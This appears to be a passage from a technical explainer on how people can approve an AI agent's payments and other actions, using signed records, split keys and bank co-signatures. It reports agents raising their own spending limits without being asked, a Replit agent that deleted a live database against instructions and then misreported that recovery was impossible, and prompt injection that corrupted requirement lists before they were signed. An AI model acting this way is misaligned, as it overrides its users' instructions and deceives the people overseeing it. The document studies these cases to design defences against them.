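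The payment service could sign without the record, so the arrangement depends on the service checking the record every time. The bank could check it instead, as in the I-HITL design, but only if the bank supports the record's format.

### A record for the €40,000 payment

The service first writes the payment in a canonical form, which has a fixed order of fields, no optional spaces and only one way to write each value:

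```
{"action":"pay","amount_cents":4000000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"2026-1187","payee_account":"DE89370400440532013000","payee_name":"Example Metals"}
```

Hashing this text gives a short digest. Without a canonical form, two programs could write the same payment differently and get different digests. Decimals often cause this. Kodathala and colleagues report that with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, three of five sample decimals would produce a different digest in a verifier written in another programming language. Such a mismatch blocks a valid approval but doesn't let a bad one through. Writing amounts in whole cents avoids the problem.

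The phone then signs a record like this one, which has made-up values:

| Field | Sample value | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | payment-approval-v1 | Passing off a signature made for another purpose, such as a login |
| Service | payments.example.com | Using the approval at another service |
| Action digest | 8c1f…e27b | Changing the amount, account or any other detail |
| Approver | finance-manager-01 | Approval by someone without the authority |
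| Nonce | 51d0…9a3c | Presenting an old approval as a new one |
| Expiry | December 9, 2026, 15:10 UTC | Paying long after the manager agreed |
| Limits | One payment | Repeating the payment |
| Signature | 3045…b91d | Forging the record or altering any field above |

When the agent asks for the payment, the service does the following:

1. It computes the digest of the payment it is about to make and compares it with the one in the record. If the agent has changed the account number, the digests differ and the service refuses.
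2. It looks up the manager's public key in its own list and checks the signature. It can't rely on a key supplied with the record, because the agent could sign with a key of its own and attach the matching public key.
3. It checks that this manager may approve payments of this size.
4. It confirms that the format and the service name are the ones it expects.
5. It compares the expiry time with its own clock.
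6. It looks for the nonce in its list of used approvals and, if the nonce is new, adds it. This has to be a single indivisible operation, or two copies arriving at the same moment could both pass.
7. It signs the payment order and sends it to the bank.

If the server crashes between the last two steps, the approval counts as used even though the bank may not have received the order. Someone then has to check with the bank before the manager approves the payment again.

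### The EU rule on payment codes

Kodathala and colleagues trace their design to a 2018 EU regulation on customer authentication, which requires a similar link, called dynamic linking, for remote payments. The payer's authentication code must belong to a specific amount and payee, and the payer must see both while authenticating. If either one changes, the code is no longer valid.

A dynamically linked code for a €40,000 payment to a supplier won't work for €41,000 or for another account, unlike a six-digit code from an authenticator app, which isn't tied to the amount or the payee.

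An approval object extends this from the amount and payee to every detail of the action. That matters for actions with no amount or payee, such as publishing a software release, where the digest could cover the file, version number and destination.

### Mandates in AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 as an open way for shopping agents to prove what a buyer approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the approval objects mandates and uses two for each purchase. The merchant receives a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and the companies that handle the money receive a payment mandate.

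The merchant first signs the finished order. Both mandates contain a hash of that signed order, so an agent can't attach the approval for one order to another. A "trusted surface" shows the mandates to the buyer and obtains the buyer's signature. The trusted surface and all checks by the merchant and the payment companies must use ordinary, predictable code without a language model.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an alternative in which the agent's provider signs with its own key, instead of one on the buyer's device, and the other companies keep a list of providers they trust. This signature shows only that the provider vouches for the buyer's consent. If an attacker controlled the provider's signing system, the buyer's device would offer no protection.

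Version 0.2 also covers purchases made while the buyer is away. The buyer signs an open mandate that sets conditions, such as buying a certain pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The agent later signs the final order with its own key, and the merchant checks the order against the buyer's conditions. The open mandate names the agent's key, so another program that copied the mandate couldn't use it.

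AP2's protection against repeat purchases is weaker. It forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the first attempt, but a compromised agent could ignore this rule. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference code enforces a total budget only if the company using it stores earlier purchases and supplies them for each check. Otherwise, two purchases that each fit the budget will both pass, even if their total exceeds it. In their other tests, AP2 reliably tied approvals to the right amount and payee.

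AP2 is not yet a finished standard. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would review and develop it. The first version supports "pull" payments such as cards. Bank transfers are planned but not yet supported, so the company in the example couldn't yet use AP2 for its €40,000 transfer.

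### The Agent Authenticator

The *Agent Authenticator*, a design published in November 2026, covers many kinds of services, including code repositories and cloud platforms. A separate program holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs requests on the agent's behalf. A person first uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and the actions that need approval each time. The finance manager could let the agent download invoices but require approval for every payment.

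When the agent requests a payment, the program sends the details to the manager's phone. The phone signs a digest that covers the service's address, a one-time challenge, a counter, the mandate and the payment. The software that manages the agent's network connection supplies the address, so the agent can't obtain a signature for one website and use it on another. If the counter doesn't increase, the service treats the key as copied and revokes it.

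The service checks the agent's key, signature and mandate, and then the manager's approval. If all four are valid, it issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key. The service must also restrict the token to the approved payment, because a broader one would let the agent make other payments until it expired.

The design does not yet have a full implementation or performance measurements, and its security analysis is informal. It also doesn't protect against an attacker with administrator rights on the agent's computer.

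### EP-QUORUM for several approvers

Some payments need more than one approval. In *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, Schrock (2026) proposes rules for combining several signed approvals. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. The current version expires on March 10, 2027.

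The company writes a policy that names the eligible approvers and their roles, the number of approvals required, and the time allowed between them, which is 15 minutes by default. For the €40,000 payment, the policy might require the finance manager and then the compliance officer. Each signs a separate record containing the same action digest. The service accepts the set only if all the signatures are valid and the approvers are different people with different keys. Without the key check, one phone registered under two names could count as two people. The service must also get the policy from a source it trusts, because an agent that supplied the policy could reduce the number of approvals required.

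The September 2026 version corrects a mistake in how earlier versions proved the order of approvals. Each approver used to sign a digest of the previous request without its signature, so someone could prepare all the requests in advance and collect the signatures in reverse order. Now the compliance officer signs a digest of the manager's complete approval, including the signature, so the manager has to sign first.

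An approver can also sign a refusal, which leaves evidence that the service can take into account, whereas a share holder who refuses to take part in a split-key signature may leave no trace. The draft also recommends recording how long each approver had the request open. An approval two seconds after the request appeared suggests that nobody read it, though the system that sends the requests could falsify these times.

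Schrock acknowledges that the rules can't prevent approvers from colluding. The new method for proving the order has no formal proof, and the three test programs come from the same team. The draft forbids describing a split key as EP-QUORUM approval, because combining enough shares doesn't prove that different people reviewed the action.

### A gateway that runs only the stored action

Checking a record doesn't help if the agent can change the payment between the check and the transfer. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that avoids this by keeping its own copy of the action. Like the custodian in SUDP, it runs on a separate machine and carries out approved operations for the agent. For the supplier payment, it works as follows:

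1. The agent sends the payment to the gateway, which converts it to canonical form and rejects any field it doesn't recognize.
2. The gateway's policy allows the payment, refuses it or requires approval. If approval is necessary, the gateway stores the payment and gives the agent only a reference number.
3. The manager's phone loads the approval page directly from the gateway. The page displays a description that the gateway wrote from the stored payment.
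4. If the manager approves, the phone's passkey signs a digest covering the payment, the reference number and a nonce.
5. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt, which anyone with the manager's public key can check later.
6. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and makes the stored payment. If the agent sends different details this time, the gateway refuses.

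The gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a request that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature. These times exclude network delay and the time a person needs to decide.

The team analyzed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that the model has none. It proved that every payment requiring approval matches one the manager approved earlier, and that each single approval leads to at most one payment. The main results rest on three assumptions:

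- The manager decides from the gateway's description, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the manager can register the first passkey in the manager's name.
- The approval page shows the same payment that the passkey is about to sign.

When the team removed any one of these, Tamarin found a way to get a payment through without genuine approval. The assumption about the page is needed because a passkey, like a security key without a screen, doesn't display what it signs, so someone who controlled the gateway could obtain a signature for a different payment. That person could also make the payment without asking anyone, so the main harm added by obtaining the signature would be a receipt that falsely implicated the manager.

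The proof also assumes that the gateway and the phone are secure and that the agent has no other way to make a payment.

### Approval in ten agent runtimes

The same team examined the approval features of ten runtimes, the software frameworks developers use to run agents. They tested nine, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval feature.

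Eight approval features could be tested for whether the action that ran was the one approved. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to change after approval. Most features also didn't fully limit each approval to a single use. In five cases, an approval could take effect again after someone restored an earlier saved state of the agent's work.

None of the ten runtimes produces a signed record that an outsider could verify. They generally store an approval as a yes or no, which doesn't show who gave it or exactly what they saw.

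These results apply to the features as supplied in autumn 2026, and a careful developer can fix several of the problems. The team did not test proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Still, a company that switches on a runtime's approval feature shouldn't assume it works like the record in the €40,000 example. Microsoft's toolkit comes closer because it ties each approval to one exact action, which it allows only once, but it doesn't require the approver's signature.

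### Errors made before signing

A signature protects a record from changes after signing, but it can't correct a mistake that was already there. If the manager approves a payment to a thief's account number, every check in the sample still succeeds.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured a similar problem in groups of cooperating agents. One agent extracted the user's requirements from a request, software signed the list, and other agents made a decision based on it. Signing worked well against changes in transit, and no altered list led to a decision that broke the requirements. The researchers then added one hostile line to the request itself, before the list was signed. They also tested a set of checks on the list before signing:

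| Model | Bad decisions without the hostile line | Bad decisions with it | Harmless requests that the checks refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

Every bad decision under this attack came from a list that was wrong before the software signed it, and no person reviewed the lists. The checks stopped all of these decisions, but the researchers had based the checks' word lists on the same fixed phrases the attack used, so a new attack would probably succeed more often. The models were small, and stronger ones may extract requirements more reliably.

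### Permissions that the screen doesn't show

A person can read every displayed field correctly and still authorize more than they intended. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coffee subscription bought with a digital currency. The buyer agrees to pay a merchant at most $25 by Friday. The wallet displays a permit for the buyer to sign, with the right merchant, amount and date.

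However, Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. Once someone submits it, the merchant has the right to take $25 from the buyer's account and send it to any address, with no time limit. Anyone who steals the merchant's key a month later can use that right.

The team generated 2,130 similar signed objects and tested them on the blockchain programs that process them. In 1,680 cases, the object allowed a transfer that the buyer's instructions ruled out. Of these, 265 passed checks of both the displayed fields and expiry date and a list of permitted addresses. Simulating the intended payment missed half of those 1,680 cases, because a standing right moves no money until someone uses it.

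The team's checker, Closure, works out every transfer that an object could permit and compares each one with the buyer's instructions. It rejected all 1,680 unsafe objects and accepted the other 450. The team wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, but it also used an independent testing tool to look for attacks it had missed.

An approval object for a single bank transfer carries less of this risk, because the transfer has one fixed effect. The risk is greater if the manager approves a direct debit, a new user account or a change to access rights, because each allows further actions later. The phone should show both the fields in the request and what the approval will make possible.

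### Approving a goal

The manager could sign a record approving the goal "pay this month's supplier invoices". The agent would then choose each supplier, amount and account, and the signature would cover none of those choices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should decide on permission each time an agent uses a tool, because broad permission at the start can't account for what the agent reads and decides later. For instance, an invoice with hidden instructions might arrive after the manager has signed.

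The payment service can decide on each payment without asking the manager, by checking it against conditions the manager has signed, such as a list of suppliers and a limit for each one. AP2's open mandates work this way. The agent chooses anything the conditions leave open, so a mandate that names the suppliers but not their account numbers would let the agent pick the accounts.

Limits on total spending are harder to enforce when several companies process the payments. Surapani and colleagues list such limits among the main unsolved problems. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for this in 2026 and invited comments until September 30. The draft proposes shared services where merchants and card issuers could look up a customer's instructions and track a cumulative budget.

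The company also needs to know what the agent did with an approval. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a request was permitted from evidence of what ran. The manager's signed record is evidence only of permission. In AP2, the merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts that contain a hash of the mandate, which connects the approval to the reported result. For a bank transfer, the company can store the bank's confirmation with the approval record and compare their amounts and account numbers.

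## Split keys and signed approvals compared on one action

The €40,000 supplier payment can depend on the finance manager's phone in three ways:

- With an approval service, a payment service holds the company's whole signing key. It signs the payment order after checking an approval object from the phone.
- With a split key, the agent's server and the phone each hold a share and make the signature together. The payment service has no key and only delivers the signed order.
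- With two signatures, the server and the phone each have a complete key of their own. The bank pays only if the order carries a valid signature from both.

With either design, the bank pays after the manager approves if nothing goes wrong. The designs differ when an attacker controls one of the machines, the phone is missing, or the manager makes a mistake.

### A compromised agent or payment service

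In all of these designs, a compromised agent can request a €90,000 payment to a thief, but it can't complete the payment without the phone. If each payment also needs a share or a signature from the agent's server, the agent can block every payment by withholding it. With an approval service, the manager could enter payments directly, without the agent.

A split key gives the agent more to attack. The phone has to compute jointly with the agent's server, and the threshold ECDSA flaws of 2023 let a dishonest participant learn the other side's share. In the other two designs, the phone sends only ordinary signatures, which don't reveal its key however the agent behaves.

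The two designs differ more when the payment service is compromised. With signed approvals, an attacker who controls the service can skip the approval check and sign any payment without the phone, and the bank receives a valid signature. Keeping the key in secure hardware doesn't fully solve this. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, points out that there are practical attacks on the interfaces of such hardware, and that anyone who gains unauthorized use of the key bypasses the approvals. Running the approval check inside the hardware protects against tampering with outside software, but the whole key is still in one place.

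In the other designs, a compromised payment service can delay, lose or hold back an order, but can't create or change one. Only the bank could move the money on its own. A company that uses an approval service has to trust that service as fully as Breckenridge and colleagues trust the bank in their proofs.

### A missing phone

A missing phone is easiest to handle with an approval service. An administrator can add a deputy's public key to the service's list, and the deputy can approve the payment a few minutes later. But an agent that got into the administrator's account could add an approver just as easily.

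A deputy can help with a split key only if the company prepared a share or a backup in advance, whereas with two signatures the company has to register the deputy at the bank. Santander's *Terms and Conditions for Remote Data Transmission* (2025) require new signers to send their public keys both electronically and in a letter signed by the account holder or a representative. Registering a signer this way takes longer than editing a list, but an agent can't do it from its server alone.

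A manager about to board a flight could also approve known payments early. Sambrook and Sovio describe a similar option for software changes, in which the operator approves the exact content beforehand and the hardware later signs only that content. Early approval works for payments if the approval service enforces the payment date. With a split key, the phone would have to send its contribution early, and the agent could then complete the payment at any time.

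### An approval given by mistake

None of the designs can detect that the manager has approved the wrong payment, but they differ in how long the manager has to cancel it. An approval service can hold the payment for a day. With a split key, the manager loses control when the phone sends its partial result, so any waiting period has to come before that.

A bank that collects several signatures can keep an incomplete order open. EBICS is a standard that companies use to send payment files to European banks. Under Santander's EBICS terms, customers can recall a file until it has all the required signatures, and the bank may delete orders that are still incomplete after a time limit. An EBICS application form from SIX, a Swiss financial infrastructure company, lists separate commands for viewing, signing and canceling such orders. A manager who signs first can therefore still cancel the order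 until the compliance officer signs.

The bank may also catch a wrong account number. Under Santander's terms, the bank must verify the payee of a single euro transfer. For a file with several transfers, the customer can waive this check by choosing a different order type. An agent that prepares the files might avoid the check by bundling a bad payment with another payment, so the company should ask the bank to enable only order types that include the check.

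### Who has to check the approval

A signed approval protects the company only if whoever can make the payment checks it honestly. *HDP* (2026) describes a protocol that records what a person authorized an AI agent to do, and acknowledges that the protocol doesn't enforce the authorization. A split key doesn't depend on an honest check by the payment service, because nobody can sign the payment alone.

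This difference nearly disappears when the bank checks both signatures. The phone's signature is then an approval object for the exact payment, and only the bank can move the money, so an attacker who takes over the company's payment service gains nothing by skipping a check there.

The two designs still differ in how someone might bypass the phone. The two-signature rule is a setting at the bank, and a fraudster might persuade the bank to require only one signature. A split key has no such setting, but the fraudster could try to register a new public key.

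Companies can already use two-signature payments, but the rules don't give an AI agent the same role as a person. Under Santander's terms, only the customer and its authorized representatives can authorize an order. A program can register as a "technical subscriber", whose signature only delivers files. The agent's server would sign in that role, and the manager's signature would authorize the payment. For large payments, the company can agree with the bank that two people must sign. According to IBM's *Configure User Permission*, French banks support only single and delivery signatures, so the options vary by country.

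Safe's shared accounts on Ethereum count separate signatures in a similar way. Porechna adds the condition that no add-on module or administrator can bypass the count.

Porechna also compares how easily each kind of system can change its signature algorithm, which matters for companies moving to post-quantum signatures. With an approval service, the company replaces the service's key and keeps its approval process. With a split key, it has to replace the shares, the signing protocol and the backups. With separate signatures, the signers can switch at different times, as long as the bank accepts both algorithms.

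None of the designs Porechna surveyed does all three of these things: work with an unchanged verifier, prevent anyone from signing alone, and let the company change algorithms without rebuilding the approval system. The paper doesn't prove that such a design is impossible.

### The designs side by side

| | Approval service | Split key | Two signatures at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes at the bank | None | Usually none | Must register both keys and require both signatures |
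| Evidence of who approved what | Signed record kept by the company | None in the signature | Signatures on the order |
| Limits and standing permissions | Service enforces them and keeps totals | Phone enforces them | Bank enforces limits agreed with the company |
| Revoking a manager's approval rights | Remove the manager's key from the service's list | Replace the shares and erase old ones, or create a new key | Ask the bank to block the manager's key |
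| Privacy | Bank can't tell who approved | Bank can't tell who approved | Bank knows who signed |
| Offline use | Phone can sign a stored payment offline | Possible with split RSA, but other schemes need messages back and forth | Phone can sign a stored payment offline |
| Recovery after losing the phone | Register a new phone with the service | Use a backup share or create a new key | Register a new phone with the bank |

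A split key may need the bank's consent even though the bank's software doesn't have to change. Santander's terms assign each key to one person, who must be able to keep sole control of it. A key that the manager shares with an agent's server may break that rule.

Limits are only as secure as the process for raising them. In Breckenridge and colleagues' tests of spending limits protected by emailed codes, nine of the ten models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, raised their own limit to pay invoices in at least one of 20 runs, although nobody had attacked them or told them to raise it. The company should therefore require the manager's phone for changes to a limit as well as for payments above it.

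Standing permissions need similar care. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, recommends approving only low-risk actions in advance, and only for one mission. The equivalent for a supplier's fixed monthly fee would be a permission to pay it that expires after a year.

Blocking a key at the bank also affects who pays for a fraud. Under Santander's terms, if a user was careless, the company may be liable for misuse that happens before it asks the bank to block access, up to the agreed transaction limit. The bank bears losses from misuse after the request. Neither the limit nor the bank's responsibility for later losses applies if the user acted fraudulently.

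An auditor can check old approval records offline, but Schrock notes that checking whether the approver's key was still valid requires current information about registrations and revocations.

### Why a joint signature doesn't show who took part

A valid signature from a 2-of-2 key shows that both shares were used, as long as nobody has a copy. A valid signature from a 2-of-3 key shows that two of the holders signed, but not which two.

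In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the key was 6. Once any two holders have multiplied their shares for signing, as in FROST, the results add up to that key:

| Holders who sign | Multiplied shares (modulo 11) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server and phone | 9 and 8 | 6 |
| Server and safe | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| Phone and safe | 9 and 8 | 6 |

A Schnorr signature depends only on the sum of the two key shares, so with the same nonce and challenge, every pair of shares with that sum produces the same signature. The bank therefore can't distinguish a payment the manager approved from one that an agent signed with a stolen backup. The manager also can't use the signature to prove that their phone played no part.

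Poelstra (2019), in *Threshold signatures and accountability*, describes the same problem for a 2-of-3 wallet with one key in offline storage. After a theft, the owner would want to know whether someone used the offline key, but an ordinary threshold signature can't show this.

### Accountable threshold signatures

The simplest solution is for each person to sign separately and for the verifier to count the signatures. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) gives the example of a bank that requires three of its five executives to approve a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the signatures identify who approved it.

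On a public blockchain, however, separate signatures show everyone who the signers are and how many must agree. This tells an attacker whom to target and how many people to deceive. Boneh and Komlo designed a scheme that hides this information from the public but lets an investigator with a secret tracing key recover it. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The executives produce a signature that identifies them, such as a set of separate signatures.
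2. A program called the combiner encrypts this signature with the tracer's public key.
3. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains a valid signature from enough executives.
4. The verifier checks the proof without learning who signed.
5. If someone suspects fraud, the tracer decrypts the signature and identifies the signers.

A group of signers can't make the tracer attribute their signature to a different group. If the combiner's secret key leaks, outsiders may learn who signed, but they still can't forge a signature or make the tracer attribute one to the wrong group.

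Boneh and Komlo also give more efficient versions based on Schnorr signatures. For five executives, one version produces a signature of 24 numbers and curve points, or about 770 bytes. Three separate Schnorr signatures take only 192 bytes, so a small group would choose this scheme for its privacy rather than to save space. For large groups, another version produces signatures about 40 times shorter, though tracing takes longer. Ordinary Schnorr software can't verify signatures from either version, so the company would need a bank or blockchain that supports the new format.

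The tracer could abuse its key by secretly checking who signs each payment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, divide the combining and tracing among several parties. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds hidden witnesses to the tracing.

Tracing identifies whose keys made a signature, but it doesn't show whether those people reviewed the payment. If an agent stole the manager's key and signed with it, tracing would identify the manager.

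### Signatures saved for later

On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a financial platform on the Solana blockchain. Any administrative action needed approval from two of the five members of Drift's Security Council. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, the attackers tricked two members into signing transactions that handed over control of the platform.

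A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after signing. These transactions used durable nonces, which keep a signed transaction valid indefinitely. BlockSec (2026) reports that the attackers spent weeks preparing on the blockchain. Drift described a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers in a statement quoted in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026).

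The council's two-signature rule worked as designed, since two authorized members had signed. A split key would not have helped, because a saved joint signature is just as usable as two saved separate ones.

The signed message therefore needs an expiry date that the verifier enforces. An expiry date in an approval object stops the approval service from signing too late, but doesn't affect a payment order that the service has already signed. With a split key, the bank never receives an approval object, so the date has to be in the payment order itself. If the bank's format has no field for it, the phone can wait until the day of the payment to send its partial result.

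The unique number that stops the bank from paying an order twice can also help cancel a saved order. If the company gets a harmless order with the same number to the bank first, the bank will reject the saved one. But with a 2-of-2 key, the agent would have to help sign the replacement, and a compromised agent would refuse, so the manager should be able to cancel an order alone, for example by calling the bank.

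Refreshing the shares doesn't cancel a saved signature, because the public key stays the same. The company would have to ask the bank to stop accepting that key.

### Adding an approval record to a split key

Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments manage all three. A split key alone does little for traceability, but the phone can produce a readable approval record along with its partial result:

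1. The manager reads the payment and approves it.
2. The phone signs a record of the payment with a separate key of its own.
3. The phone sends the record to an archive that the agent can't edit, and waits for confirmation.
4. The phone sends its partial result to the agent's server.

The order of the last two steps matters because an agent that received the record and the partial result together could discard the record. The bank still receives one ordinary signature. An auditor can compare the company's payments with the archive, and a payment without a record suggests that someone signed without the phone, perhaps with the backup in the safe. However, the archive has to be available for every payment, or the phone will keep waiting.

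Poelstra describes a way to tie the record to a Schnorr signature by adding a hash of the record to the nonce. In the earlier Schnorr example, the combined nonce was 9 and the public value *R* was 6. Suppose hashing the original *R* together with the record gives 4:

- The new nonce is 9 + 4 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, so the new *R* is 2² = 4.
- If the challenge is 3, the second part of the signature is 2 + 3 · 6 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11.
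- The bank receives (4, 9) and checks it like any other signature.
- An auditor who has the record and the original *R* recomputes the hash. Multiplying 6 by 2⁴ gives 96, which is 4 modulo 23 and matches the signature.

If someone changes the record, the hash no longer matches. Before signing, the phone can check that the signature will commit to the right record. It must pick a new nonce for each attempt, even if only the record has changed. At least one signer must also keep the record and be willing to show it to the auditor.

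Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, combines separate signatures with a different kind of shared secret. Each approver signs the payment with an ordinary key, and the approvers jointly compute a seal:

seal = *k*₁ · *x* + *k*₂

Here *x* is a hash that identifies the payment, and the approvers hold Shamir shares of the secret numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂. For example, if *k*₁ is 3, *k*₂ is 5 and *x* is 6, the seal is 3 · 6 + 5 = 23, or 1 modulo 11. The manager, at position 1, has the shares 5 and 9, and computes 5 · 6 + 9 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. The compliance officer, at position 2, has the shares 7 and 2, and computes 7 · 6 + 2 = 44, or 0 modulo 11. At position 0, the line through these two results has height 12, or 1 modulo 11, which is the seal.

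The verifier checks both the signatures and the seal. A thief who stole the approvers' signing keys would pass the signature check but couldn't compute the seal without their shares. To prove that their results are correct, the approvers reveal the shares they used, so each pair of secret numbers works for only one payment. The company must prepare these numbers in advance, and the verifier needs software to check the seal. A bank that accepts only ordinary signatures can't use this design directly. The company could put the design in front of hardware that holds the whole signing key, but an attacker who compromised that hardware could again sign alone.

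SUDP combines approval and access differently, by having the phone send both a signed approval and the key that unlocks the stored password.

### When the extra machinery is worth having

If the bank can require separate signatures, the company should usually start with them. The order then includes evidence of who approved it, and the phone needs only ordinary signing software. Checking several signatures takes slightly more computation than checking one, but *AuthGuard-R* suggests that waiting for people to respond may cause most of the delay.

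A split key is more useful when the verifier accepts only one signature and the company can't change that, as with many blockchain accounts and software updaters. It is worth the added complexity if a single bad action could cause a large or permanent loss and the company doesn't trust any one server with the whole key. For frequent small payments that the bank can recall, an approval service on a well-protected machine is probably enough, and it makes limits and deputies easier to manage.

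A company that splits its key should add the approval record when more than one set of holders can sign. The record takes little effort to keep and can help show whether someone used the backup share. Traceable threshold signatures make sense only if the signers' identities must stay secret and the verifier supports the new format. Porechna's seal is meant for rare, high-value transfers by firms that look after digital assets. For the €40,000 payment, a second person's signature at the bank would be much easier to set up.

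## Which AI actions a missing share can stop

The finance manager can stop the agent's €40,000 payment by not approving it, but the agent may have another way to move the money. It might be logged in to the company's online banking, or email an accountant who enters urgent payments by hand. The share on the phone controls one signature, and the bank may not require that signature for every payment.

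### The coverage condition

A missing share stops an effect if the agent cannot cause that effect without the split key. To check this, the company can list every combination of keys, accounts and people that would be enough to cause the effect, and confirm that each one includes the phone. The rule for counting shares is the same check applied to a single key, but this list must also include ways to cause the effect without that key.

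For a €40,000 transfer to a thief, the list might look like this:

- the server's share and the phone's share
- an online banking login that the agent can use
- a direct debit that the company has already authorized
- an accountant who enters payments when the agent asks
- a bank employee who registers a new public key after a convincing call

Only the first combination includes the phone. The manager has no real veto until the company blocks the other four, for example by having the bank refuse any large payment that lacks the jointly made signature.

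The result also depends on how broadly the company describes the effect. A missing share can easily stop "a signed transfer from this account", but stopping "a loss of €40,000" is much harder, because the agent could order parts on credit and leave the company owing the money. The company should start from the harm it wants to prevent rather than the step that the key controls.

### Seven kinds of action

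| Action | Effect of a missing share | Routes that may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blockchain transfer | Blocks it | Earlier spending permissions, saved transactions, recovery keys |
| Signed software release | Blocks it | Harmful code in an approved release, unsigned settings, old versions |
| Legally binding e-signature | Blocks the signature, but not always the agreement | Emails and clicks that also form a contract |
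| Call that uses a sealed credential | Blocks it, or only delays it if the agent can reset the password | Password resets, open sessions, other logins |
| Command to a machine that accepts only signed commands | Blocks the command | Manual controls, false sensor readings |
| Message to a person | None | Any channel the agent can use |
| Action through an account the agent already holds | None | The account itself |

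**Blockchain transfers** fit the condition best, because the network won't move money from an ordinary account without a valid signature and no bank employee can make an exception. The company still has to check for permissions it has already given, such as the permit in the coffee subscription example.

**Software releases** are also a good fit if customers' computers install only signed updates. The agent can't publish a new version without the phone, but if it helps write the program, it can hide harmful code in a version that the manager later approves. Some programs download settings without checking a signature, so the agent might switch on a hidden feature after the release. If the updater accepts old versions, the agent could send customers one with a known security flaw.

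A missing key share blocks an agreement that needs an **e-signature** only when someone requires that signature. If a bank requires a Smart-ID signature on a loan agreement, the AI can't complete the agreement without the missing share. In many countries, though, a company can also commit itself by email or by clicking "accept", so the missing share may not prevent the AI from placing an ordinary order for parts.

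**Sealed credentials** keep the agent out of the supplier's portal as long as it can't get a new password. Many portals email reset links, so an agent that can read the mailbox can set its own password, and the missing share only delays the login by a few minutes. The company should have reset links sent to an address the agent can't read.

**Machines** can check signatures too. A valve in a chemical plant might open remotely only after a signed command. An agent without the phone's share could still ask a technician to open the valve by hand, or send false temperature readings to an automatic controller that then opens it. Waiting for approval can also be dangerous, for example if a tank overheats while the manager is on a flight. Commands that make the machine safe should therefore work without the phone.

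**Messages to people** need no signature to have an effect. The company could make its mail server hold every outgoing email for approval, but an agent with internet access could send messages through another service. A message can also get around a block that the company thought was complete, for example by asking an accountant to enter a payment by hand.

**Existing accounts** are the easiest gap to overlook. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on agents, describes an incident on the coding platform Replit in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told an agent not to change anything, but the agent had working credentials for the live database and erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told the user that nobody could restore them. A split key for the company's payments would not have prevented this, but one for deleting data could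 have if the company had also taken away the agent's credentials.

### A veto over the last step

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a person to control an automated process. A gate prevents the process from acting until the person contributes, while a switch lets the person step in on a process that runs by itself. A split key is a gate, so a payment that needs a manager's share doesn't happen while the manager is asleep. A waiting period after the manager's approval adds a switch, because the payment then goes ahead unless someone cancels it.

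The manager can't use the share to direct the agent's work. The agent decides which suppliers to contact, which offers to present and when to ask for approval. If it presents only overpriced offers, the manager can reject them all, but the company then has no parts. The manager also can't use the share to make the agent pay an honest supplier on time.

Withholding the share can't undo a completed payment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that reversing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. It adds that emergency shutdowns work only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger them. A manager who reads every request can respond to something unexpected, but if the phone asks only about certain requests, someone has to anticipate which ones will matter.

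The manager also can't control new keys and accounts. An agent can create a blockchain account in moments. The account starts empty, but the agent could ask customers to pay into it and then spend that money without the phone. The company therefore has to control who can open accounts in its name and who can change the payment details on its invoices.

### Shareable execution control

A key could instead control whether an AI system runs at all. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, proposed research on "shareable execution control", which would give several parties control over parts of a system's operation. In their example, two institutes each worry about the risks the other might take with a new AI technology. If each gave the other some control over how it used the technology, both might be less inclined to race.

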